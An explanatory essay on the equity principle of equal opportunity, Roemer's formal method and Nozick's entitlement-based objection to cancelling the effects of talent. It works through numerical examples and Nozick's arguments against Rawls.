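# Two objections to equity principles based on circumstance: Nozick on entitlement, Rawls on a guaranteed minimum

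## The equity principle and the two objections to it

One widely used approach to justice, the equity principle, judges inequalities in income, health and schooling by their causes. It holds that inequalities due to circumstances are unfair, while those due to effort are acceptable. *Circumstances* are factors beyond a person's control that affect their outcomes, such as parentage, race or inborn talent. *Effort* covers the factors for which society holds the person responsible, such as how hard they study or work. Economists mostly call this principle equality of opportunity. Philosophers place it within luck egalitarianism, a family of views on which it is unjust to be worse off through bad luck rather than choice.

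The equity principle requires more than open competition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* defines formal equality of opportunity, or "careers open to talents", as a system in which anyone may apply for a desirable post and the best-qualified applicant gets it. A society can meet that standard even if the children of the rich win nearly every post because they went to better schools, or if the quick-witted earn ten times what the slow earn. Both results are unfair under the equity principle to the extent that the winners owe their lead to family or inborn talent.

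The label "equity principle" comes from *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), a report by the Computing Community Consortium (CCC), an American organisation of computing researchers. The principle is the first of four framing remarks near the start of the report. The report followed a two-day workshop that the CCC held at Harvard in May 2019 on fairness in algorithms, such as those that screen job applicants, inform bail decisions or score borrowers. David Parkes of Harvard and Rakesh Vohra of the University of Pennsylvania chaired the workshop, and the participants included the Yale economist John Roemer, who devised the best-known formal version of the principle.

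CCC takes outcomes such as educational attainment, health and employability to depend on circumstances, such as race, height and social origin, and on "effort variables", for which individuals are "assumed to be responsible". CCC holds that inequalities due to circumstances, holding other factors fixed, are unacceptable and justify intervention, while inequalities due to effort, holding circumstances fixed, "may be considered acceptable". It states the first judgment without qualification but the second only as a permission, and it doesn't specify how large a gap effort can justify.

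CCC concedes that the line between effort and circumstance is hard to draw in practice. It may be impossible to separate effort from a circumstance such as parental wealth, and circumstances can shape a person's incentive to try. In the data, unobserved effort may also be correlated with observed circumstances, and observed effort with unobserved circumstances.

Each objection takes up one sentence in a footnote to the word "acceptable". CCC writes that some argue individuals are "entitled to benefit from their draw in the genetic lottery", and cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 book. It writes that others argue equity requires that everyone be "guaranteed a minimum level of welfare irrespective of circumstance or effort", and cites the philosopher John Rawls's 1971 book. The footnote has no page references, and CCC's bibliography lists Nozick's book but omits Rawls's.

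The two objections imply opposite faults in the equity principle. If Nozick is right, some inequalities due to circumstances are fair, so a government that applies the principle corrects too much. If the argument for a guaranteed minimum is right, some inequalities due to effort are unfair, and the same government corrects too little, at least for the worst off.

*Natural endowments*, which Nozick and Rawls also call natural assets, are inborn talents and traits. *Entitlement* is a right to something based on how the holder acquired it. It differs from *desert*, a claim based on merit or on what a person has done. For example, the winner of a fair raffle is entitled to the prize but has done nothing to deserve it. Nozick's objection is about entitlement, so it can succeed even if nobody deserves their natural endowments. A *guaranteed minimum*, or floor, is a level below which society lets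 no one fall. In CCC's wording of the second objection, the floor protects the idle as well as the unlucky.

### Types and ranks

Roemer first proposed his formal version in 1993. CCC cites a later survey, Roemer and Trannoy (2016), *Equality of Opportunity*. A draft of that survey, Roemer and Trannoy (2013), gives the full method.

The first step is to pick an outcome, say income, and list the circumstances that affect it. Everyone with the same circumstances belongs to the same *type*. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, gives an example with five circumstances. Sex, race and rural or urban background take two values each, and parental income and IQ take four levels each. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 types. In a population of about a million, the average type has about 8,000 members, enough for a meaningful distribution of income within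 it.

Incomes still vary within a type, and Roemer attributes that variation to effort. Effort is hard to compare between types because circumstances influence it too. Children of professionals tend to stay in education longer, partly because everyone around them does, so counting years of schooling would give them credit for their upbringing. Roemer therefore measures effort by a person's rank within their type. Suppose that Jack is a white man from an advantaged background and Jill is a black woman from a disadvantaged one, and that each is at the 60th centile of the income distribution of their own type. Roemer counts their efforts as equal, even if Jack spent many more hours studying. The typical level of effort in Jill's type is part of her circumstances, which she did not choose. She is responsible only for how she did relative to others who started where she did. Roemer adds that the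 comparison makes sense only if there is a causal account of why Jill's circumstances made it harder to study.

Let v(t, π) be the outcome of the person at rank π in type t, where π runs from 0 at the bottom of the type to 1 at the top. Opportunity is equal when, at every rank π, v(t, π) is the same for all types. Outcomes may still rise with rank within a type.

No actual policy will achieve this exactly, so Roemer and Trannoy need a way to choose among imperfect ones. At each rank they find the type that does worst, and they average those lowest outcomes over all the ranks. The best policy is the one that makes this average as large as possible:

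maximise, over the available policies, ∫₀¹ minₜ v(t, π) dπ

Making everyone equally poor would equalise opportunity too, but it would score badly on this rule.

Roemer and Trannoy illustrate the effect with an invented health ministry that has a budget of $3,000 a head. A quarter of the population is poor and the rest rich. Both groups get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. Healthy living, which represents effort, lowers the risk of each disease. To achieve the highest average life expectancy, the ministry would spend $1,915 on each case of cancer and $10,571 on each case of tuberculosis. The equal-opportunity rule shifts spending towards tuberculosis, with $686 for each case of cancer and $13,027 for each case of tuberculosis. This reduces the gap in life expectancy between rich and poor at the same rank to less than a year. Within each group, people who live more healthily still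 live longer, and the ministry does not try to change that.

The method's weak point is that it attributes to effort everything the listed circumstances don't explain. If a researcher has no data on childhood illness, for example, its effects are counted as effort. The effects of luck are too. Roemer accepts this and treats measured inequality of opportunity as a lower bound on the true figure.

He also leaves each society to decide, by its own view of responsibility, which factors belong on the list of circumstances, a position he calls pragmatic. The choice matters for the first objection. CCC's three examples of circumstances do not include talent, although its footnote classes the genetic lottery as circumstance; Roemer's example includes IQ. If a society left natural endowments off its list, it would treat earnings from talent as the result of effort and let them stand, so the objection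 as CCC states it would not apply there.

### Compensation and reward

Economists split the principle into two parts: *compensation*, which means removing inequalities due to circumstances, and *reward*, which concerns how far outcomes should follow effort. *Equality of Opportunity, Moral Hazard and the Timing of Luck* (2017) gives the usual definition, which includes both parts. Policy nullifies the effect of circumstances, and effort earns its reward. This is stronger than CCC's version, in which unequal results of effort are merely permissible. Roemer (2002) stays close to the weaker reading. He writes that equality of opportunity "finds no moral bad" in inequality due to differing effort, which doesn't imply that people are entitled to what they gain from it.

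Roemer and Trannoy say they have no theory of how large the reward for effort should be. They write that the instruction to remove the effects of circumstances is clear, but the permission to let effort count is imprecise. This is one of two reasons they give for why equality of opportunity is not a complete theory of distributive justice. The other is that they have no complete account of what people are responsible for. Considerations from outside the theory may therefore limit how unequal a society should be. A guaranteed minimum could be one of them, so the second objection seems less of a refutation than CCC's footnote suggests.

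Roemer says the left stresses one part, that nobody deserves the poor results of a bad start, and the right stresses the other, that people deserve a return on their effort. He regards the emphasis on desert as part of the right-wing use of the theory.

### Four people and a fixed total

A numerical example illustrates both objections. Four people share a total income of 240. Two are talented and two are not, and in each pair one works hard and the other idles. Talent is the only circumstance, so there are two types with two ranks in each. "Hard worker" and "idler" mean the higher and lower rank within a type.

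| | Talented hard worker | Talented idler | Untalented hard worker | Untalented idler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before redistribution | 100 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Equity principle | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| Equity principle plus a floor of 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Floor of 50 alone (one possibility) | 70 | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Under the equity principle, people who make the same effort each receive the average of their incomes, whatever their talent. The hard workers' 100 and 60 become 80 each, and the idlers' 60 and 20 become 40 each. Talent no longer affects income, and hard work still brings 40 more than idling.

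Nozick would object on behalf of the two talented people, who lose 20 each. If they acquired their 100 and 60 through free exchange, then on his view they are entitled to the money, and the principle takes too much from them. The table cannot show whether they did. As Roemer and Trannoy summarise Nozick's theory, the justice of a distribution depends on its history, and in particular on whether that history was free of extortion, robbery and slavery, so two societies with identical figures could differ completely in how just they are.

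A defender of the floor would object that the idlers have only 40. If everyone should have at least 50, that is too little, even for someone who idled. The equity principle even makes matters worse in one respect. Before redistribution, only the untalented idler had less than 50, but afterwards the talented idler does too, having dropped from 60 to 40.

Adding a floor of 50 to the equity principle means taking 10 from each hard worker and giving 10 to each idler. The talented and the untalented still do equally well at each rank, so opportunity remains equal in Roemer's sense, but the return to hard work falls from 40 to 20. Roemer and Trannoy's averaging rule ranks the two results equally, because the lowest outcomes at the two ranks are 80 and 40 without the floor and 70 and 50 with it, and both pairs average 60. A defender of the floor can therefore accept all of the compensation part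 and disagree only about how much effort should be rewarded.

A floor without the equity principle is a different policy. The untalented idler needs another 30 to reach the floor, and the floor itself does not determine who pays. If the talented hard worker pays it all, the result is 70, 60, 60, 50, as in the table. If the other three pay 10 each, it is 90, 50, 50, 50. Either way, the talented hard worker ends up with more than the untalented hard worker, which the equity principle rules out. Nozick would still have little reason to welcome the change, because in the first case the talented hard worker gives up 30, compared with 20 under the equity principle.

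The example leaves out incentives. Its total stays at 240 however the four divide it, but real people may work less if the state takes more of what they earn, or if they can get nearly as much without working. The total would then fall, and the people the transfers were meant to help might end up with less.

The example is also simpler than most real cases, because talent adds the same 40 to income whether its owner works or idles. Suppose instead that talent raises income mainly through work, so that the four start with 120, 60, 40 and 20, again a total of 240. Equal incomes for equal effort still means 80, 40, 80 and 40. But the state must now take 40 from the talented hard worker and only 20 from the talented idler, although their talent is the same. Anyone who thinks the state should leave the results of effort alone will object that it is now taxing effort. Taking a flat 30 from each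 talented person and giving 30 to each untalented one avoids that objection, but it leaves the four with 90, 30, 70 and 50. The two hard workers then have unequal incomes, and so do the two idlers.

This problem is general. *Ex Ante Versus Ex Post Equality of Opportunity*, by Fleurbaey and Peragine, distinguishes two versions of the reward part. On the "liberal" version, people with the same circumstances should receive the same transfer. On the "utilitarian" version, inequality among people with the same circumstances does not matter, and policy should maximise the sum of their outcomes. Fleurbaey and Peragine then consider a requirement weaker than either, that among people with the same circumstances, a small enough sacrifice by someone who receives more resources is worthwhile if it brings a large enough gain to someone who receives less. They prove that no ranking of policies can satisfy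 this requirement and also always favour narrowing the gap between two people of equal effort and unequal circumstances. So even before considering CCC's objections, a supporter of the equity principle has to decide which part gives way when the two conflict.

### Rawls and Nozick before Roemer

Rawls supplied the idea behind the equity principle, so it is odd that CCC's footnote presents him as a critic of it. He held that no one deserves a greater natural capacity or a more favourable starting place in society, and called such advantages "arbitrary from a moral point of view". Roemer and Trannoy trace the later theory from this idea. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin kept Rawls's view of talents and inherited wealth and gave a larger role to people's responsibility for their own preferences. Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen revised Dworkin's account in 1989, and economists turned the debate into models.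 Roemer and Trannoy reject Rawls's main argument for his own principles but credit him with the claim that it is unjust to receive resources through the luck of birth.

Rawls was much less comfortable with the other half of the equity principle. He thought that even the willingness to make an effort depends on a fortunate family and social background. If he was right, the distinction between circumstances and effort, on which Roemer's whole method depends, is in doubt.

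Nozick was arguing against Rawls. His book came out three years after Rawls's and nineteen years before Roemer's first paper on the subject, and the concepts of types, ranks and the separation of compensation from reward did not yet exist when he wrote. One of his objections, that Rawls left out how people had chosen to develop their talents, has less force against a principle that treats effort separately and leaves its results in place. His claim that people are entitled to what flows from their natural endowments, whether or not they deserve those endowments, applies to Roemer's version as directly as it did to Rawls's.

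## Nozick's argument that people are entitled to what their talents bring

Nozick's claim that people are entitled to what flows from their natural endowments is part of his general theory of ownership, the entitlement theory. Nozick (1974) sets out the theory in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, and begins by objecting to the phrase "distribution of income" because it suggests that somebody handed the income out and might have done it badly. In a free society, he argues, people get things from one another through exchange or as gifts, and nobody centrally allocates incomes, just as nobody allocates husbands and wives. He therefore uses the neutral word *holdings* for what people own, however they came to own it.

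### Three principles of just holdings

The principle of *acquisition* sets out how someone may come to own a thing that nobody owned before. The principle of *transfer* sets out how ownership may pass from one person to another, for example by sale or gift but not by theft or fraud. The principle of *rectification* sets out what to do when someone has broken either of those rules.

Nozick argues that, in a world with no past wrongs, people would be entitled to a holding if and only if they acquired it justly or received it by just transfer from someone entitled to it. A distribution is just if everyone is entitled to what they hold. He compares this to logic, since just steps from just holdings lead only to just holdings, much as valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. The comparison is limited because whether a holding is just depends on its actual history. A conclusion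 is true if someone could have validly deduced it from truths, but thieves are not entitled to their loot merely because their victims could have given it to them.

Nozick only outlines the three principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that he never states which specific processes create or transfer an entitlement, and that he relies on his readers' intuitions instead. He attaches one condition to acquisition, adapted from John Locke, that taking an unowned thing must not leave others worse off than if they had remained free to use it. For example, the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. This condition hardly ever restricts earnings from talent. A surgeon who alone can perform some operation has not deprived her patients of anything they could otherwise have used.

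Inborn talents fit the three principles awkwardly, because nobody acquires them by an act or receives them from a previous owner. Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, therefore adds a principle of initial rights, under which each person starts life with full control over their own body and abilities, which philosophers call self-ownership. Nozick uses the term only once in his book, but Vallentyne thinks it reasonable to read the idea into Nozick's ban on aggression and his claim that people are entitled to their natural endowments.

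### Histories and patterns

The entitlement theory is *historical* because it judges holdings by how they came about. Nozick contrasts it with *patterned* principles, under which holdings should vary with some characteristic of the people who have them. Most proposed principles of distributive justice are patterned, such as those that distribute according to merit, need or, in one of Nozick's own examples, "how hard he tries".

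The equity principle is also patterned, because it distributes according to effort. It takes account of the past, since people have already put in the effort, but Nozick objects that it leaves out who made, sold or gave what to whom. If two people tried equally hard but customers willingly paid one of them more, the entitlement theory allows the difference. Nozick summarizes his theory as "From each as they choose, to each as they are chosen," which he calls a great simplification.

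In his best-known example, Nozick supposes that society has achieved whatever pattern of distribution the reader favours. Wilt Chamberlain, a talented basketball player, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people come during the season, and he ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators were entitled to their money under the favoured pattern and chose to spend some of it watching him. Everyone else still has what they had before. Nozick asks how the new distribution could be unjust.

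If the favoured pattern is the equity principle, the new distribution breaks it, because other players may train as hard as Chamberlain but they lack his height and gifts. To restore the pattern, the state must either stop people from paying him extra or keep taking the extra away. Nozick concludes that no such pattern can last without continual interference in people's lives. He allows that very weak patterns may be an exception, and Vallentyne gives a plausible example. If the rule were only that everyone should have enough each year for basic subsistence, a moderately rich society would seldom need large adjustments. The equity principle is much more demanding, since any payment for an inborn gift can upset it.

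### Four arguments for cancelling the effects of talent

Rawls objected to a free market with careers open to talents because it lets people's shares depend on factors that are "arbitrary from a moral point of view". Nozick asks how that remark could lead to the conclusion that society ought to cancel the effects of talent on holdings. He calls an argument for this conclusion a *positive argument*, and he reconstructs four that Rawls might have had in mind, which he labels A to D.

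Argument A is about desert:

1. People should morally deserve the holdings they have.
2. Nobody morally deserves their natural endowments.
3. If something undeserved partly determines a person's holdings, the holdings are undeserved as well.
4. Therefore, natural endowments should not partly determine people's holdings.

Nozick rejects the opening premise, that people should deserve what they hold. He points out that Rawls rejects it too, explicitly denying that income should follow moral desert. Rawls's *difference principle* requires social and economic inequalities to work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, so it lets talented people earn more when the extra pay encourages work that helps that group. Nozick's own theory doesn't require desert either, since it lets people give what they own to anyone, deserving or not.

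This is an effective reply to Rawls, but a supporter of the equity principle may not share Rawls's view of desert. They could say that unequal incomes must be deserved and that only effort makes them so. Nozick also answers this, though later and for another purpose. He argues that people can earn something without having earned everything they used to get it. A painter can earn the right to keep a painting without having earned the talent used to paint it. If Nozick is right, argument A also fails at its third step, because a holding can be deserved even if it rests partly on something undeserved.

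Argument B does not rely on desert. Its premises are that holdings ought to follow some pattern that is not morally arbitrary, and that differences in natural endowments are arbitrary. It concludes that holdings ought not to be distributed according to natural endowments. Nozick replies that a market does not distribute according to endowments. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that people under capitalism generally receive income in line with how much others value their services. Talented people can often offer more valuable services, so talent and income tend to go together, but the market pays for the service. Argument B would count against that result only with the added premise that a pattern is arbitrary whenever some arbitrary description roughly fits it. Nozick rejects this premise as far too strong, because every pattern roughly fits some arbitrary description.

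Argument C turns from correlation to cause:

1. Holdings ought to follow some pattern that is not morally arbitrary.
2. Differences in natural endowments are morally arbitrary.
3. If morally arbitrary differences between people help to explain why a pattern contains unequal holdings, the pattern is arbitrary too.
4. Therefore, differences in natural endowments should not give rise to differences in holdings.

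Nozick rejects the claim that a pattern of holdings is arbitrary if its causes are arbitrary. He argues that arbitrary facts help to explain how any pattern arises, including Rawls's, because under the difference principle incentive payments often go to people who happen to have rare talents.

This reply has less force against the equity principle, under which inequality should follow effort alone. The better effort is separated from circumstance, the weaker the reply becomes. Roemer's method counts luck and every unlisted circumstance as effort, so in practice arbitrary facts also help decide who gets more under his version.

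Nozick's deeper objection to both B and C is that they assume holdings should follow a pattern. He argues that people make things, usually with materials they have bought and helpers they have agreed to pay, so goods come into the world with owners. If goods instead fell from heaven like manna and belonged to nobody, people would need some rule for sharing them out. Someone might accept the history of one person's 100 and of another's 60, but still demand a joint explanation of why it is legitimate that the first has 40 more. Nozick sees no need for a further answer, because if each holding has a sound history, the two histories together explain the gap. The equity principle depends on treating the gap as a separate fact that needs its own justification.

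Argument D makes equality the starting point:

1. Holdings ought to be equal unless there is a weighty moral reason for them to be unequal.
2. People do not deserve their differences in natural endowments, and there is no moral reason why they ought to differ in this way.
3. If there is no moral reason for people to differ in one trait, that difference cannot supply a moral reason for them to differ in something else, such as holdings.
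4. Therefore, differences in natural endowments are no reason for unequal holdings.
5. Holdings ought therefore to be equal unless there is some other moral reason for inequality, such as improving the position of the worst off.

Nozick rejects the presumption of equality in the opening line. He says many writers simply assert it. In an endnote he quotes the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that dividing a cake equally among ten people would need no justification, while dividing it unequally would. But one person cuts the cake, whereas most incomes arise from a great many choices like going to one cinema instead of the one next door. Someone who makes that choice treats the two owners differently and owes neither of them an explanation. Nozick accepts that a government needs to justify treating people differently, but most holdings in a free society don't come from the government.

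Nozick also finds no argument for a presumption of equal shares that applies only among people who cooperate with one another. If trading with poorer people created such a presumption, he notes, a rich group would have a reason to refuse to trade with them, and the poorer people would lose the benefit of the trade.

### From desert to entitlement

The claim that nobody deserves their talents might still defeat one reason for letting the effects of talent stand, even if it does not show that society should cancel them. Nozick calls this use of the claim the *negative argument*. He sets out the reason it targets as argument E, which starts from the premise that people deserve their natural endowments. If people deserve something, the argument continues, they also deserve whatever flows from it. Their holdings flow from their endowments, so they deserve their holdings, and people ought to have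 what they deserve even if the result is unequal. Rawls can block this argument by denying its first premise.

Nozick offers two defences of unequal holdings that don't begin with desert. In Argument F, he claims that if a person has something, deserved or not, without violating anyone else's rights, they are entitled to whatever arises from it by a process that also violates nobody's rights. Having a talent violates nobody's rights, so people are entitled to what they make with their talents and to what others give them in exchange.

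Nozick's argument depends largely on what rights people have. He believes they have only the kind Locke described, such as rights against force, theft and fraud, and any others they specially acquire. He admits in a footnote that someone who thinks the needy have a right to part of what others produce will not accept the argument as it stands.

Argument G is the one he calls acceptable. It has the same form as argument E, with entitlement in place of desert:

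1. People are entitled to their natural endowments.
2. An entitlement to something brings with it an entitlement to whatever flows from that thing through certain types of process.
3. People's holdings flow from their natural endowments.
4. Therefore, people are entitled to their holdings.
5. If people are entitled to something, they ought to have it, and this overrides any presumption of equality.

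Nozick defends people's entitlement to their endowments mainly by pointing to what follows from denying it. Rawls wrote of treating the distribution of natural talents as a common asset. Nozick asks whether people who make little use of their talents would then be misusing public property, and whether the state could charge them a *head tax*, owed for having the talent even if they earned nothing from it. The flat payment in the second version of the four-person example works this way, because the talented idler owes as much as the talented hard worker. Nozick doubts that anyone can treat people's abilities as a resource for others and still claim not to be using the people themselves. Rawls could answer that his principles give liberty priority over the difference principle. Nozick replies that Rawls would then need to explain why liberty rules out a head tax but allows other taxes on the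 talented.

Nozick argues that people who are entitled to their endowments are also entitled to what flows from them, but only through certain types of process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case by the philosopher G. A. Cohen that shows why this restriction matters. A rolling pin rolls downhill from one kitchen into another, and the second householder innocently takes it for one she had lost. Nobody has acted unjustly, but the pin is still not hers. The process must create or transfer a right, as production and voluntary exchange do on Nozick's view, and not merely be free of wrongdoing.

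He also thinks that a right to one's labour means little without a right to what it earns. "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor", he writes, because taking the earnings of some number of hours is like taking the hours. In the original four-person example, the equity principle takes 20 of the talented hard worker's 100. If she works 40 hours a week, Nozick would compare this to making her work eight of them for other people's purposes.

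The premise that holdings flow from natural endowments looks doubtful at first, since Nozick himself lists gifts, gambling wins and chance finds among the ways people come to own things. Babcock, a former editor at Libertarianism.org, defends the premise by reading it broadly, arguing that even a gambler uses a body and a capacity to make decisions, and is entitled to use both. This reading seems strained for someone who receives an inheritance, but the entitlement theory doesn't need argument G there, because the principle of transfer already covers gifts. Argument G is most convincing for earnings from work.

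The last step, that entitlement overrides any presumption of equality, makes the argument much stronger than a claim that talent should be rewarded. Nozick treats rights as nearly absolute and leaves open an exception only for preventing a moral catastrophe.

Nothing in argument G is about desert, so Rawls's claim that nobody deserves their natural capacities does not refute any of its steps. Babcock points out that Nozick took the distinction between desert and entitlement from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. The raffle winner is entitled to a prize she does not deserve, and someone can also deserve a thing without being entitled to it. In one of Nozick's examples, a restaurant with good food and low prices may deserve a customer's visit but is not entitled to one.

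Under Argument G, effort also has no bearing on what people are entitled to. In the four-person example, if the original incomes came from free exchange, the talented idler is entitled to 60 on the same grounds as the talented hard worker is entitled to 100. The untalented hard worker is also entitled to 60, and has no claim to more for having worked harder than the talented idler. Nozick's theory therefore departs from both parts of the equity principle, because it doesn't correct for the effects of talent or guarantee that effort will be rewarded.

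### Two meanings of "arbitrary"

Nozick finds the word "arbitrary," on which Rawls's remark depends, ambiguous. Calling a fact arbitrary can mean either that there is no moral reason why it ought to be so or that nothing of moral importance depends on it.

Many facts are arbitrary only in the sense that no moral reason explains them, and they can still matter morally. Nozick's example is that there is no moral reason why a particular embryo should have had the genes for a human being rather than a muskrat. But the result matters a great deal morally, because creatures that can reason and make choices have rights and duties. Inborn talents may be similar. Nobody can give a moral reason why Chamberlain, rather than some other child, should have grown so tall, but his height may still affect what he is entitled to.

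The ambiguity matters for the equity principle, whose supporters often say that circumstances are a matter of luck. This establishes that circumstances are arbitrary in the sense that no moral reason lies behind them. To conclude that circumstances should make no difference to income, supporters need a further premise. The third step of argument D, that a difference with no moral reason behind it cannot justify another difference, would supply that premise, but Nozick disputes exactly that step.

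In a footnote, Nozick takes this idea to an extreme. Which sperm cell fertilises an egg is, as far as anyone knows, morally arbitrary. If nothing of moral significance could come from what is arbitrary, no particular person's existence could have moral significance. He adds a vaguer remark about the spirit of Rawls's view, noting that the successful cell was no more deserving than the millions that failed. He thinks people should be wary of any principle that would condemn the process that produced them.

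The footnote refutes the claim that nothing important can come from an arbitrary fact, but the equity principle is narrower than that. Its supporters can accept that each person matters, even though their conception was a matter of chance, and still object when an accident of birth leaves one person poorer than another.

### The race and the rejected suitor

In a short passage on equality of opportunity, Nozick says that we can equalise opportunities by making things worse for those who have more or better for those who have less. Improving schools for poor children, for example, does the second, but it takes resources that somebody already owns. Nozick holds that the state may not seize holdings to which people are entitled, even for this purpose, so the resources must come from owners who are persuaded to contribute.

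Nozick rejects the comparison of life to a race, which people often use to defend equal opportunity. In a race, it would be unfair to start some runners nearer the finishing line or to make others run with pebbles in their shoes. Nozick argues that in life, different people give different things to one another, with nobody setting up a prize and no judge measuring everybody's speed. They usually give without considering how much the recipient deserves or what handicaps he has overcome. A customer buying bread, for example, wants good bread and does not ask how hard it was for the baker to learn the trade.

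Nozick then imagines that the woman who became his wife had turned down another man for him, partly because of Nozick's intelligence and good looks, neither of which he had earned. He asks whether the other man could complain of unfairness, and whether the state should tax third parties to pay for cosmetic surgery and special intellectual training so that the man could compete on equal terms. Nozick thinks the answer to both questions is plainly no. The rejected man was unlucky, but nobody wronged him, and it is hard to say whom his complaint would be against.

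The example shows that losing out because of someone else's unearned advantages is not always an injustice, but it is less clear how far this applies beyond marriage. Choosing a spouse is very personal, and most people would resist any public interest in it. Hiring is less personal, and Nozick himself sees some force in the complaint of an applicant who loses a job to someone with better opportunities, though he does not think it overturns his theory.

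Nozick's general objection is that fulfilling a right to equal opportunity would require particular things and particular people's work, over which others already have rights. He thinks these particular rights leave no room for a general right to be in some condition. This is persuasive only if existing property rights are as complete as he supposes. If people held their property on condition that they helped to pay for schools, equal opportunity in schooling would not conflict with anyone's entitlement.

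### How far the argument reaches the equity principle

The equity principle resembles argument D, with effort as the accepted reason for inequality. Its supporters treat equal incomes for equal effort as the normal case and ask what could justify a departure from it. Roemer's definition of equal opportunity includes this starting point because it requires equal outcomes for people at the same rank in different types. Anyone who says that Jack's higher income needs a justification, and that his parentage and talent cannot provide one, relies on something close to the presumption of equality that Nozick rejects.

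Nozick shows that the presumption of equality needs an argument, and reports that he can't find a good one, but he doesn't show that the presumption is false. His own position has a similar gap. He concedes in the preface to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that the book contains no precise theory of the moral basis of individual rights. A reader with no prior commitment must therefore weigh an undefended presumption of equality against Nozick's thinly defended claim that people are entitled to their talents and to everything they earn from them.

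Nozick's argument is stronger as a case against intervention than as a case that unequal opportunities are fair. Someone could share CCC's view that inequalities due to circumstances are unacceptable and still agree with Nozick that the state may not take one person's rightful holdings to correct them. Private charity would still be allowed, since Nozick does not object to it.

The strength of his objection also depends on the circumstance. CCC's examples are height, social origin and race, and the entitlement theory applies to them differently.

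When employers or spectators pay for height, it works like any other natural endowment, and Argument G applies in full. CCC's footnote about the "genetic lottery" describes only this case.

Social origin includes inherited wealth, which Nozick defends by appealing to the rights of the giver. He complains that theories of justice focus on whether children should have a right to inherit and ignore whether their parents have a right to bequeath. If parents may let their child use the family swimming pool every day, he asks, why may they not leave the pool to the child when they die? On this view, an heir needs no talent or merit, only a parent who was entitled to the property. Many people who accept that workers are entitled to their earnings will hesitate to extend this to heirs. Vallentyne notes that the Chamberlain example involves only market payments, and that unrestricted gifts and bequests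 prevent later generations from having equal starting positions. The Chamberlain example therefore would not count directly against a state that taxed large inheritances but left pay for talent alone. Nozick would still object, because he thinks there should be no limit on voluntary transfers in general.

Race raises the issue of past injustice. Nozick's examples of unjust conduct include enslaving people, stealing from them and forcibly shutting them out of competition. If a group is poorer today because earlier generations were treated this way, the entitlement theory does not protect the resulting holdings and requires rectification. Nozick describes this as estimating from the available evidence what people would have held without the injustice, then bringing about that distribution or one of the likely ones. He leaves hard questions open, including how far back to go and what descendants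 owe one another, and refers the reader to Boris Bittker's *The Case for Black Reparations*.

He also recognizes that historical records will often be missing, so societies may need a rough rule. If victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would have been, and the worst-off group is the most likely to contain victims of serious injustice or their descendants, then a society might approximately rectify past wrongs by making that group as well off as possible. This rule is very close to Rawls's difference principle, though the argument for it is different. Nozick says the example may well be implausible, but he still warns that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it is clear that rectification could not justify it. He adds that past injustices might even be great enough to require a more extensive state in the short run, although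 he thinks that introducing socialism "as the punishment for our sins" would go too far.

This is a large concession, because in any country with a history of slavery, conquest or legal discrimination, Nozick's theory cannot by itself rule out heavy redistribution. Some of his followers limit the concession by applying rectification to governments as well as to property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by Ralf Bader that justice requires existing states to shrink to the minimal state that would have arisen without rights violations.

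Rectification and the equity principle can still give different results. In the four-person example, suppose that 20 of the talented hard worker's 100 comes from property that her grandfather stole from the untalented idler's family, and that everything else was acquired justly. If returning the 20 is enough to rectify the theft, the four end up with 80, 60, 60 and 40. The equity principle gives them 80, 40, 80 and 40. Both give the talented hard worker 80 and the untalented idler 40, but the equity principle also moves 20 from the talented idler to the untalented hard worker. Nozick would forbid that transfer, because neither family has wronged the other.

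## Where the entitlement argument can be resisted

In argument G, Nozick reasons that people are entitled to their natural endowments and therefore to the holdings that flow from them. To answer him, a supporter of the equity principle has to reject at least one of its premises. Some critics deny that people own their talents in the sense Nozick needs. Others accept that people own their talents but deny that this entitles them to everything they earn by using them. Left-libertarians keep a strong form of self-ownership but hold that nobody may take more than an equal share of the natural world.

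### Owning one's talents

*Nozick on Appropriation* (Cohen 1985) identifies self-ownership as the foundation of Nozick's theory. A self-owner may use his body and abilities as he wishes, but not aggressively against others. The state may force him not to harm people, but it may never force him to help them, as libertarians think redistributive taxation does.

Cohen argues that Nozick starts from ownership rather than freedom. For Nozick, as Cohen reads him, what people own determines how free they ought to be, so a worker without property who must sell his labour every day still counts as free, because the labour is his to sell. A libertarian therefore has to defend the claim that people own their talents on its own merits, and can't defend argument G just by saying that taxes reduce liberty.

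In his 1995 book *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen admitted that he could not refute the claim, but tried to show that its appeal comes from somewhere else. Most people recoil at the idea of the state taking an eye from a sighted person to give to a blind one. Cohen imagines a world where everyone is born without eyes and the state gives each baby a pair from a public stock. The eyes did not start out as anyone's own, yet taking one back later to help a blind adult seems about as bad. Cohen concludes that people are objecting to a severe intrusion into someone's life, and an income tax is far less severe.

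The libertarian philosopher Eric Mack defends self-ownership as the best explanation of many convictions, including that it is wrong to enslave, maim or conscript people even for large benefits to others. Cohen's example offers another explanation for only one of these convictions. Cohen would find it harder to explain the objection to forced labour without self-ownership. Making a healthy adult dig ditches for the needy for five hours a week would not injure her, but many people would think it wrong. Many of them accept a tax that costs her five hours' pay. They seem to care more about her control over her work than about her keeping all the proceeds.

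In *Justice as Fairness*, a late restatement of his theory, Rawls (2001) grants much of Nozick's premise. He still says that nobody morally deserves their place in the distribution of native endowments, and now calls this a truism. But he denies that society owns anyone's talents. If the question arises, he writes, "it is persons themselves who own their endowments", because the basic liberties already protect each person's physical and psychological integrity. Citizens agree to regard only the distribution of endowments, meaning the differences among people, as a common asset. Rawls says they merely regard it this way, because his theory contains no principle of ownership that would make the distribution common property.

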